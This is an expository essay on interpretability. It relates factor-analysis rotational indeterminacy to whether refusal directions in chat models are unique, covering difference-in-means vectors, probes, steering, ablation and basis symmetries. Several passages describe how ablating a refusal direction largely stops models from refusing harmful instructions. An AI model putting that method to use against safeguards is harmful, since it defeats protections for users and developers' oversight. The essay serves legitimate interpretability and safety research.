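# Rotational indeterminacy and whether refusal and harmfulness directions in language models are unique

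## Directions in a language model and the claim that one of them controls refusal

Researchers who study the inside of chat models often say that a model represents refusal as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, and that the model's state moves along this direction when it is about to decline a request. They also speak of harmfulness, truth and sentiment directions. The idea has practical appeal because researchers can measure and monitor a direction.

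Psychometricians, who study mental tests, ran into a related problem in the 1930s. Their method, factor analysis, explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables called factors, each corresponding to an axis in a small space. They found that they could rotate the axes and explain the scores equally well. This is called rotational indeterminacy, and it means that a good fit alone cannot justify the name a researcher gives an axis. Whether the refusal direction has the same problem depends on how researchers obtained it and what their tests could have shown.

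### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the result is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its values at one layer and one token are the model's activations there, and they define a point in a space with that many dimensions.

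Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the stream as having no privileged basis. Because no individual coordinate is special, researchers look for meaning in directions, which usually combine many coordinates.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results. If r is a direction of length one, then x·r measures how far the activation x extends along r, and (x·r)r is the projection of x onto r, the part of x that lies along that direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

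A cosine that would seem small in two or three dimensions can be far from chance in a space with many more. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares a refusal direction with a direction for a compliant persona and reports cosines of −0.180 in a Llama model and −0.279 in a Qwen model, while no cosine with a random direction exceeded 0.045 in size. A cosine of −0.279 is an angle of about 106 degrees, which is close to a right angle but several times further from one than any of the random comparisons.

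The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They separate a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the weak version is hard to refute. The survey recommends tying each claim to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. An experiment it describes shows why the definition matters. Linear classifiers applied to a network that had learned the board game Othello could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%.

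### Where a direction comes from

The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means, which requires no training. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages each set's activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other. The weakness of this method is that the vector includes every average difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are also longer, or more often about chemistry, the vector will contain length and chemistry too.

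Another method trains a linear classifier, or probe. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·x plus a constant, and training adjusts the weights w until the sum separates the two sets of prompts. The weights w can then be treated as a direction, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why it need not be the intended one. Suppose that the activations have two coordinates and that true and false statements differ only along the horizontal axis. Suppose also that an unrelated feature varies along the diagonal and so disturbs both coordinates. The difference in means lies on the horizontal axis, as it should. The best classifier tilts away from that axis because subtracting some of the vertical coordinate cancels part of the disturbance, which separates the sets better. If the unrelated feature and the background noise both have a variance of one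 along each coordinate, the best weights are proportional to (2, −1), about 27 degrees off the axis.

In their experiments on true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found that difference in means generalised about as well as other probes and identified directions with more causal influence on the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a related result in two test systems, where ordinary least-squares probes put most of their weight on directions that had little effect when the researchers intervened on them. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights and used intervention results to set its strength, the probes shifted toward directions that did have an effect but lost some accuracy. However, the paper's theory covers probes for continuous quantities, and a refusal probe is usually a yes-or-no classifier.

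Difference in means is not clearly the better method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares it with a classifier on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the two standard methods gave different vectors for the same refusals. The class averages picked up the topic of the questions and how current they were, while the classifier relied mainly on the opening words of refusals. These were refusals for lack of knowledge, and nobody has yet checked whether their direction coincides with the one for safety refusals.

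There is a more basic reason to keep the two apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference in means is a displacement in activation space, whereas classifier weights are a rule that assigns a number to each point in that space. Both are lists of the same length, so software can compute a cosine between them. But the cosine is meaningful only after one has chosen how to measure lengths and angles, because stretching a coordinate increases the displacement along it and shrinks the weight on it.

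The remaining method optimises a vector for its effect on behaviour instead of computing it from a difference between averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, start from a random vector and use gradient descent to adjust it until interventions along it change whether the model refuses, with a penalty for changing its answers to harmless requests. Because the researchers optimised the vector to control refusal, its success at doing so is not evidence that it resembles anything the model computes on ordinary prompts.

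### Steering and ablation

A direction that correlates with refusal may play no part in producing it. Two interventions test whether it does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction r to the activations while the model runs, turning x into x + αr, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component along r, turning x into x − (x·r)r. If steering makes the model refuse prompts it would normally answer, then adding r is sufficient for refusal under those conditions. If ablation stops the model from refusing prompts it normally refuses, then something along r was necessary for refusal.

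Both tests need controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes random vectors among its controls. The vector's length matters in steering, because a longer vector gives a larger push at the same α. Ablation depends only on the line the vector lies along, so doubling the vector's length or reversing its direction would not change the result.

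### The experiments of 2024

The claim about refusal in its current form comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded residual-stream activations on harmful instructions, which the model usually refused, and on harmless ones, which it usually followed. They then took the differences between the mean activations for the two sets.

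This gave them many candidate vectors for each model, one for every combination of a layer and a token position near the end of the prompt, because the averages differ across layers and tokens. The researchers compared the candidates on separate prompts by how strongly each one affected refusal when ablated and when added, and by how little it disturbed the model otherwise. They kept one per model. Ablating that vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones.

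This is strong causal evidence. The same simple contrast worked across model families and sizes, adding the direction induced refusal while ablating it reduced refusal, and each intervention changed only one dimension out of thousands. The side effects were small on most standard benchmarks, with the exception of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues later compared two vectors on this benchmark. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without intervention, 47.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated and 51.4 with their optimised direction ablated. Some TruthfulQA questions touch on subjects that models treat cautiously, so part of the drop may come from changes in refusal. Even so, the two vectors both controlled refusal but had different effects on TruthfulQA scores.

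The title claims more than the experiments show. "A single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, which the experiments support, or that only one direction does so, which they were not designed to test. The search ranked candidate directions and kept the best one, so it would report one vector per model no matter how many candidates met the criteria. Every candidate was also a difference in means, so the search left almost all of the activation space unexamined. Arditi and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they call the result an "existence proof" and leave open what the vector means.

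Yao and colleagues also object on formal grounds that the steering experiment uses the estimate as a displacement with a definite length, while the ablation experiment uses it as a line without one. They argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either use establishes. This seems a minor problem if the claim is only that one trained model contains a line along which both interventions work, because the line is the same in both. It matters more when someone calls the vector a property of refusal in general, or compares its length and angles across layers and models.

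### What "the refusal direction" can mean

The phrase "the refusal direction" can imply three claims. The existence claim is that there is a direction along which steering and ablation control refusal. The uniqueness claim is that no other direction does so, apart from its multiples. The third claim is that the direction is a unit of the model's own computation, a single quantity that some layers produce and others use. People easily move from the existence claim to the other two, and a small invented example shows how much the claims differ.

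Suppose that a model's activations have only two coordinates and that later layers produce a refusal whenever their sum exceeds 4. Harmless prompts sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (3, 3), so the difference in means is the diagonal, (3, 3). Adding enough of it to a harmless prompt causes a refusal, and ablating it from a harmful prompt leaves (0, 0), which the model answers. The diagonal therefore passes both tests, but so does the horizontal axis. Adding 5 units along it moves a harmless prompt to (5, 0), over the threshold, and ablating it moves a harmful prompt to (0, 3), under the threshold. The vertical axis passes for the same reason, and so does every direction between the two axes.

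This model has more than one refusal direction, and which direction counts as the basic unit is a separate question. The diagonal is a defensible choice because the later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates. The two axes are equally defensible if earlier layers compute the coordinates separately, for example one for violent subject matter and one for illegal intent. Steering and ablation give no reason to prefer either choice. Even if only one direction passed both tests, uniqueness would not settle the question, because that direction could still be a mixture of quantities that the model computes separately.

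The example is artificial, but later work on real models gives reasons to take it seriously. Wollschläger and colleagues and Joad and colleagues report several distinct directions that control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

The uniqueness claim requires a direction to be what statisticians call identifiable, meaning that the data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to specified harmless changes such as sign or scale. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) define a steering vector v as identifiable if no vector other than a multiple of v produces the same distribution of outputs across all prompts and steering strengths. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable. Adding a small vector v to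 the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then adding any multiple of u to v leaves its effect approximately unchanged.

The proof holds only in that linear approximation. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, and the set of vectors with no effect on any prompt could be much smaller than the argument implies. Even so, matching behaviour does not by itself determine a unique vector. Identifiability results can also be positive. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes an "all-or-none" theorem from 2024 that, under certain conditions, a linear property of the kind in question holds either in every model with the same output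 distribution or in none of them.

"Canonical" is a stronger condition than "identifiable". A choice is canonical if the structure of the object already determines it, leaving the researcher nothing to decide. For example, the difference-in-means formula gives exactly one vector for two given sets of prompts, a layer and a token position, so the vector is identifiable relative to those choices. It is canonical only if something in the model also determines those choices, as well as the use of averages rather than classifier weights. Arditi and colleagues chose the layer and position by looking for a strong and clean effect on behaviour. That is a sensible rule for finding a vector that works, but a different rule could have given a different vector.

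## Why the axes of a factor analysis can be rotated

The freedom to rotate the axes in factor analysis follows from the algebra of the model, so we can say exactly what the data determine and what the researcher has to choose. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the method in 1904. He proposed that one general factor, which he called g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the 1930s, L. L. Thurstone allowed more than one factor, which created the rotation problem.

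### The model and the proof

Suppose that a large number of people take p tests. The factor model for one person's scores is

x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of a person's p test scores, each standardised to have mean zero and variance one across people, and f is the list of the person's scores on m common factors, with m much smaller than p. Λ is a p × m table of loadings, whose entry in row j and column k is the weight of factor k in test j. ε is the unique part of each score, which consists of measurement error and any ability that only that test requires. In a language model, prompts would replace people and the coordinates of the residual stream would replace tests, so a column of Λ would be a direction in activation space.

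The model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated with the unique parts. The covariance matrix of the tests is then

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ is the covariance matrix of the factors, Ψ is the covariance matrix of the unique parts, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. In the simplest version the unique parts are also uncorrelated with one another, so Ψ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The researcher observes x and has to infer everything else.

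Take the case of uncorrelated factors with variance one, so that Φ is the identity matrix I. An orthogonal matrix R is one for which RRᵀ = I. Multiplying by it turns or reflects a set of axes without changing any length or angle. Now replace the loadings Λ by ΛR and the factors f by Rᵀf:

(ΛR)(Rᵀf) + ε = Λ(RRᵀ)f + ε = Λf + ε = x

Cov(Rᵀf) = RᵀIR = I

The rotated factors and loadings give every person the same test scores, and the new factors are still uncorrelated with variance one. The rotated solution therefore fits exactly as well as the original and meets the same assumptions. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* that without restrictions on the loadings, the loading matrix Λ is "never identifiable".

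With m factors, R has m² entries. Each of its m columns must have length one, and each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs of columns must be at right angles, which leaves m(m−1)/2 angles to choose freely. That is one angle for two factors, 10 for five and 45 for ten. With a single factor, only the sign is arbitrary.

If the factors may correlate, any invertible matrix T can replace R. The loadings become ΛT and the factors become T⁻¹f. When the scale of each factor is also free, all m² entries of T can be chosen freely. Setting each factor's variance to one reduces the number of free choices to m² − m. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) leaves the scale free and requires at least m² constraints to remove this freedom, while Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, starts from factors with variance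 one and requires at least m² − m. With five factors, these counts are 25 and 20.

### Two readings of the same four tests

An invented example shows how much the interpretation can change while the fit stays the same. The table gives the loadings of four tests (vocabulary, reading, puzzles and mazes) on two uncorrelated factors, before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Contrast | Variance explained |
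|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.64 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.36 |
| Puzzles | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Mazes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For vocabulary and reading, the verbal and spatial factors give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.48. The general and contrast factors give 0.57 × 0.42 + 0.57 × 0.42, which is also 0.48 after rounding. For vocabulary and puzzles, both the original and the rotated factors give zero. With the rotated factors, the product for the contrast factor is negative and cancels the product for the general factor.

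A psychologist with the verbal and spatial loadings would report two separate abilities, while one with the rotated loadings would report a general ability that helps on every test and a contrast between people who lean spatial and people who lean verbal. Someone who scores 1 on both the verbal and the spatial factor scores 1.41 on the general factor and 0 on the contrast, but both pairs of scores predict 0.8 on vocabulary and 0.8 on puzzles.

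The general factor is the more surprising result, because the verbal tests in this example are uncorrelated with the spatial ones. Its loadings all have the same sign only because of the choice of angle, even though that pattern can look like strong evidence of a shared ability. Any angle other than 45 degrees would give another pair of factors with the same fit.

The example leaves out a problem separate from rotation. With four tests and two factors, the data do not determine the unique variances either, as Steiger (1994) points out in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*. For instance, loadings of 0.96 and 0.5 on the verbal factor would also give a correlation of 0.48. A third test for each ability would remove this problem but not the rotation problem.

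*The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934), first given as a 1933 address to the American Psychological Association, describes a study in which 1,300 raters each thought of someone they knew well and underlined the adjectives that fitted. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among 60 adjectives, but the analysis did not show what those factors were. Thurstone compared the traits to points on the surface of a ball, with traits that tend to occur together placed close to each other. The points keep their positions relative to one another wherever the axes of the ball are placed. He concluded that researchers can determine how many factors they need without determining what the factors are.

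Thurstone made a similar objection to Spearman's g. Researchers could assemble several batteries of tests, each with its own single common factor, but a mixture of tests from those batteries would need more than one factor. By Thurstone's account, Spearman used a set of perceptual tests as the reference for g. Thurstone replied that verbal or arithmetical ability would have served equally well, and that a preference for perceptual tests could be justified on psychological grounds but not statistical ones.

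### What rotation leaves unchanged

Rotation doesn't change the common covariance ΛΦΛᵀ, which is the part of the tests' covariance that the factors account for. Its diagonal contains each test's explained variance, or communality, shown in the last column of the table. Allowing for rounding, 0.8² + 0² and 0.57² + 0.57² both equal 0.64. Rotation also doesn't change the unique variances in Ψ or the subspace that the columns of Λ span, because the new columns are combinations of the old ones. These results also hold when the factors are allowed to correlate.

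Rotation does change the individual loadings, including how many are zero and which tests a factor affects. People look at these when they name a factor. According to Sturma and colleagues, earlier work on the unrestricted model therefore concentrated on whether the data determine the common covariance or, equivalently, the unique variances.

Thurstone suggested paying less attention to the axes and more to clusters of tests. He analysed nine tests that W. P. Alexander had given and found two clusters, one of verbal tests and the other of performance tests such as mazes and picture completion. The angle between the clusters does not depend on the axes, so he thought clusters could define mental abilities. This solves the rotation problem but makes the answer depend on which tests the researcher includes. Ten slightly different maze tests would form a tight cluster whether or not there is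 a distinct ability to solve mazes. Thurstone also recognised that a set of tests might need several factors and contain no clusters. He still hoped eventually to find axes that correspond to independent genetic elements, which would require evidence from outside the test scores.

Most researchers since then have kept the axes and looked for a good rotation. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (Tuazon, Abubo and Olea, 2025) describes exploratory factor analysis as using rotational indeterminacy to look for loadings that researchers can interpret. Many standard methods, such as varimax, aim for loadings that are mostly near zero. Tuazon and colleagues instead prefer the rotation that gives questions with similar meanings similar patterns of loadings. Their method can give a definite answer because it uses the wording of the questions, which the correlations do not contain, but the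 answer is only as good as the assumption that similar wording reflects similar causes.

### More data and principal components

A larger sample would not help the researcher choose between the two sets of axes. It would make the estimated correlations more precise, but the verbal and spatial factors imply exactly the same correlations as the general and contrast factors. If a million people took the four tests, the estimates would be very close to 0.48 and 0, and both sets of loadings would fit them equally well. When the scores follow a normal distribution, their means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so no other statistic could distinguish the two solutions. Scores that are not normal can contain information about which axes to choose, but a method that fits only correlations does not use it.

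Principal component analysis selects one set of axes by applying a rule about variance. The first axis is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later axis is the direction at right angles to the earlier ones with the most remaining variance. The variance along each component is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Software returns the same components for the same data, apart from their signs, but the axes depend on the variance rule as well as the data.

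Principal components are unique because of the rule that orders directions by variance. If a researcher keeps the first two components, any other pair of axes in the same plane would reconstruct the data with the same error, so fit gives no reason to prefer the components. Ordering by variance makes sense for compressing data, but it is less clear why a mental ability, or a quantity that a neural network computes, should lie along a direction of greatest variance.

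The rule also does not determine the axes when eigenvalues tie, as they do in the four-test example, where the correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.48, 1.48, 0.52 and 0.52. Every direction in the plane of the two leading components has a variance of 1.48, so none of them comes first. In a real sample, chance differences would break the tie and the software would print two definite components, but a new sample could give quite different ones. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, show that this instability remains at any sample size if the true eigenvalues are equal.

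Nearly equal eigenvalues also cause problems. Szwagier and Pennec derive a rule for when to treat two neighbouring eigenvalues as equal, using a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. With 1,000 samples, they recommend doing so whenever the gap is less than 21% of the larger eigenvalue. Their criterion is known to favour simple models, but the alternatives they tried still gave thresholds of around 10 to 20%. In all but one of the standard datasets they tested, at least one pair of eigenvalues was close enough to be treated as equal, and some of these pairs belonged to the leading components that researchers usually interpret.

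Suppose each verbal test in the example had a correlation of 0.1 with each spatial test. The two largest eigenvalues would then be 1.68 and 1.28, a gap of 24%, and with 1,000 people a researcher could expect two fairly stable components, a general one and a contrast between the verbal and spatial tests. But two abilities with a correlation of about 0.2 would explain the same correlations equally well, so the stable components would not be the only reasonable description. If the correlation between verbal and spatial tests were 0.05 instead, the gap would fall to 13%, and the eigenvalues would count as tied under the rule.

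Szwagier and Pennec recommend interpreting the whole subspace when eigenvalues are close. They tried this on 500 small patches from photographs of flowers. The individual components were hard to interpret. Sampling many directions from a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional subspace revealed families of smooth patterns at different orientations, which made each subspace a better unit of description than any axis in it.

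### Fixed axes do not determine individual scores

Even when a researcher has good reasons for one set of axes and knows Λ, Φ and Ψ exactly, the model does not determine how much of each factor a particular person has. Psychometricians call this second problem factor score indeterminacy. It arises because there are more unknowns than observations. In the four-test example, the researcher must infer two factor scores and four unique parts for each person from only four test scores.

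Waller (2023) notes in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that infinitely many sets of factor scores fit any such model, and that few textbooks mention this, although E. B. Wilson pointed it out almost a century ago. Steiger stresses that this indeterminacy would remain even if the researcher could test the entire population. A larger sample would not remove rotational indeterminacy either.

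The size of the problem depends on how well the tests predict the factor. Let f̂ be the best linear prediction of a factor from the test scores, and let ρ be the correlation between f̂ and the factor. The prediction then has variance ρ², whereas the model requires the factor to have variance one. To make up the difference, take any variable e that has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with the tests. The scores f̂ + e satisfy the model, and so do the scores f̂ − e. Both sets have variance one, so their correlation equals their covariance:

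ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

Louis Guttman introduced this quantity in 1955 as an index of indeterminacy. It is the lowest correlation that two sets of scores can have when both fit the model. Peeters works through the case where ρ² = 0.5. The prediction then has a correlation of 0.71 with the factor, which many researchers would consider good, but the minimum is zero, so two sets of scores could fit the tests equally well and be uncorrelated. For the verbal factor in the four-test example, ρ² is about 0.70 and the minimum is about 0.40.

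Psychometricians have disagreed about how much this matters. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that researchers should report it. Peeters agrees but argues that reporting it does not remove the problem, because the predicted scores still lack the variance that the model assigns to the factor. Bartholomew's view seems adequate for estimating a person's score, since a standard error expresses what the researcher does not know, but it is less satisfactory for saying what the factor is, because two uncorrelated variables cannot both be verbal ability.

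Score indeterminacy is easy to confuse with rotation, but it does not change the loadings and can occur with a single factor. Wilson raised it as an objection to Spearman's g, which is a single factor and so cannot be rotated.

### What changes with thousands of coordinates

Adding tests reduces score indeterminacy, but adding people does not. For uncorrelated factors like those in the example, ρ² = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum over the tests of the squared loading divided by the unique variance. Vocabulary contributes 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 to the verbal factor's S and reading contributes 0.36/0.64 = 0.56, so S is 2.34. With ten such pairs of verbal tests, S would be 23.4, ρ² would be 0.96, and the correlation between rival sets of scores would be at least 0.92. Many weak loadings can have the same effect. If 4,096 variables each had a loading of 0.1 on only one factor, the same one for all of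 them, the minimum correlation would be about 0.95.

H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the indeterminate part of g disappears as the number of tests goes to infinity. Peeters proves a more general version for several factors, correlated or not. The main conditions are that the number of factors stays finite, that each factor affects a fixed share of the variables, and that these effects do not shrink towards zero as researchers add variables.

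Steiger had criticised earlier arguments of this kind as circular, because they assume that the same few factors underlie an unlimited number of tests nobody has given yet. This objection is serious for a psychologist with twelve tests, but weaker for a language model, because researchers can already record all of its thousands of coordinates.

Activations probably don't satisfy the other conditions, though. Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables, and a network might use more features than that. Assuming a unique part for each variable is also harder to justify for activations than for test scores. A vocabulary test has its own sources of error, but the residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are a choice of axes. Unique parts that are uncorrelated in one set of coordinates will generally be correlated after a rotation, unless they all have the same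 variance. The theorem allows some correlation among unique parts, but its conditions still refer to particular coordinates.

Score indeterminacy does not arise in this form in most work on refusal, because researchers choose a direction r and compute x·r from activations that they have in full. Steiger calls such a weighted sum of observed variables a component, and its scores are exact. The uncertainty returns when someone treats x·r as a measurement of something unobserved, such as the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. The number of coordinates alone does not determine how closely the component follows that quantity.

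Having more coordinates does not remove the freedom to rotate the axes. Peeters shows that as the number of variables grows, the predicted scores converge on the true factors, and that rotated predictions converge equally well on the rotated factors. If the conditions of the theorem held for a language model, researchers could locate each prompt within the common subspace almost exactly, but they would be just as free to choose axes for that subspace as a psychologist with the same number of factors and only a few tests.

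## Two further sources of non-uniqueness in neural networks

A psychologist who rotates factors changes the axes but not the test scores. In a neural network, a researcher can also rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match, which changes every activation but none of the outputs. This gives no reason to doubt that a refusal direction is unique. Within one fixed network, adding different vectors to the activations may also have the same effect on the outputs. That could be a reason for doubt, but only to the extent that experiments find such vectors.

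In the factor model x = Λf + ε, rotating the factors replaces Λ with ΛR and f with Rᵀf, which leaves x unchanged. Rotating the residual stream instead replaces x with Qx, where Q is an orthogonal matrix with one row per stream coordinate. The loadings become QΛ but f does not change, so each factor keeps its value on every prompt, and its column of loadings is the old column written in new coordinates.

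### Turning the residual stream

Let x be the vector that the stream carries for one token. To turn the stream by Q, a researcher multiplies the initial token vectors and everything the layers write by Q, and replaces every matrix W that reads from the stream by WQᵀ. A layer that used to receive Wx now receives

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = W(QᵀQ)x = Wx

which is the same input as before. The layer therefore computes the same output u and adds it to the stream as Qu, and the new sum is Qx + Qu = Q(x + u). The same cancellation happens at every later layer and at the final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes this symmetry for transformers and most other architectures.

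If Q rotates every activation x to Qx, it rotates their averages too, so a difference-in-means direction r becomes Qr. The projection of an activation onto the direction is unchanged, since (Qx)·(Qr) = xᵀQᵀQr = x·r. Steering gives Qx + αQr = Q(x + αr), which is the original steered activation in the new coordinates, and the same holds for ablation. Cosines between directions don't change either.

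The invented model from earlier refuses when its two coordinates add up to more than 4, and its harmful prompts are at (3, 3). Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves those prompts to (0, 4.24), and the rule becomes "refuse when the second coordinate exceeds 2.83". The rotated model looks simpler because the diagonal refusal direction is now a coordinate axis. But the original horizontal axis, now a diagonal, still passes the steering and ablation tests, so the rotation leaves the ambiguity between the two directions unchanged.

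The symmetry also holds in practice, despite the rounding in computer arithmetic. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of a trained model with 200 million parameters. The model's test loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02, and the rotation changed it by much less than retraining with a different random seed would.

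### How normalisation limits the freedom

That model used a form of normalisation chosen to allow rotation. Most transformers rescale the stream before passing it to a layer, and the usual methods treat coordinates separately. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Rotation does not change the root mean square, but it can turn the separate gains into an operation that mixes coordinates. For example, if a two-coordinate stream has gains of 2 and 1, the equivalent operation after a 45-degree rotation is the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which no list of gains can express.

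A simple way around this is to multiply the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector. This leaves the function unchanged and removes the gains from the normalisation, so the stream allows every rotation. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay where they are, the only orthogonal changes left are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and reverse the signs of some. The proof requires that no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation step. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair, although single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. It allows reordering, but a sign change has to apply to all coordinates at once.

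Sweeney tested these rules on seven architectures. Permitted changes moved the output scores by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. By contrast, reversing signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by 105.8. In another test, a permitted relabelling preserved the effects of steering vectors to within 0.0001, while none of the ten largest coordinates in a vector kept its position. A list of the coordinates that matter most for refusal would therefore describe only one of several equivalent ways of storing the model, even though the direction would keep its effect in all of them.

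### Preferred axes from training

A trained model's activations can differ systematically between coordinates even when its architecture allows every rotation. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and such outliers would hardly ever occur. In their 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer. The extreme values disappeared after a random rotation of the activations.

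To find the cause, they removed the coordinate-specific parts of LayerNorm, but the outliers remained. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers used but not in the stream's own coordinates. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause.

The path of training with Adam depends on the coordinates. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, this reduces each weight's gradient to its sign, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1). If we turn the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again along (1, 1), but turning this back gives a step along (1, 0). Plain gradient descent steps along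 the gradient, so its path turns with the coordinates and ends at the same function.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam causes the outliers by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. The test used a small model because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers at this scale.

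The same dependence appears inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. An attention head uses two weight matrices only through their product, so both can be rotated without changing what the head computes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by such a rotation. The pairs stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56% in relative size. Adam does keep pairs together if they differ only by a signed permutation, which is also the kind of change that RMSNorm allows with its gains in place.

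It is less clear whether models benefit from having preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues found that their rotated models trained as well as the original. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that a 124-million-parameter transformer trained worse when the researchers randomly rotated its parameters, and worse still when a rotation mixed parameters from different layers. The results are compatible because Elhage and colleagues rotated activations, and Adam still worked in the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

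This has only a modest practical effect on refusal. Difference in means doesn't depend on preferred axes, and there is no reason to expect refusal to lie along an outlier coordinate just because Adam made it large. However, a coordinate 20 times larger than the rest can contribute heavily to a dot product, so a cosine between two directions may depend on a few outliers, which is worth checking.

### Models trained from different seeds

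The choice of coordinates doesn't affect a direction within one model, but it matters when comparing directions between models, because a vector from one model is a list of numbers in coordinates the other may not share. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied this with nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with a 512-dimensional stream. The versions had the same architecture but different random seeds.

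McCann used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild each activation from a few active items in a large dictionary of directions. The encoder determines which items are active, and the decoder adds up their directions. McCann applied an SAE trained on one model to the activations of the others and scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and were negative through most of the network.

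For each pair of models and each layer, McCann then fitted the single rotation R that brought the second model's activations closest to the first model's on the same text. The original SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on the rotated activations. A model with 104,000 parameters, trained to match brackets, gave a similar result. So a large part of the difference between these models is a rotation, and a modest amount of text is enough to find it.

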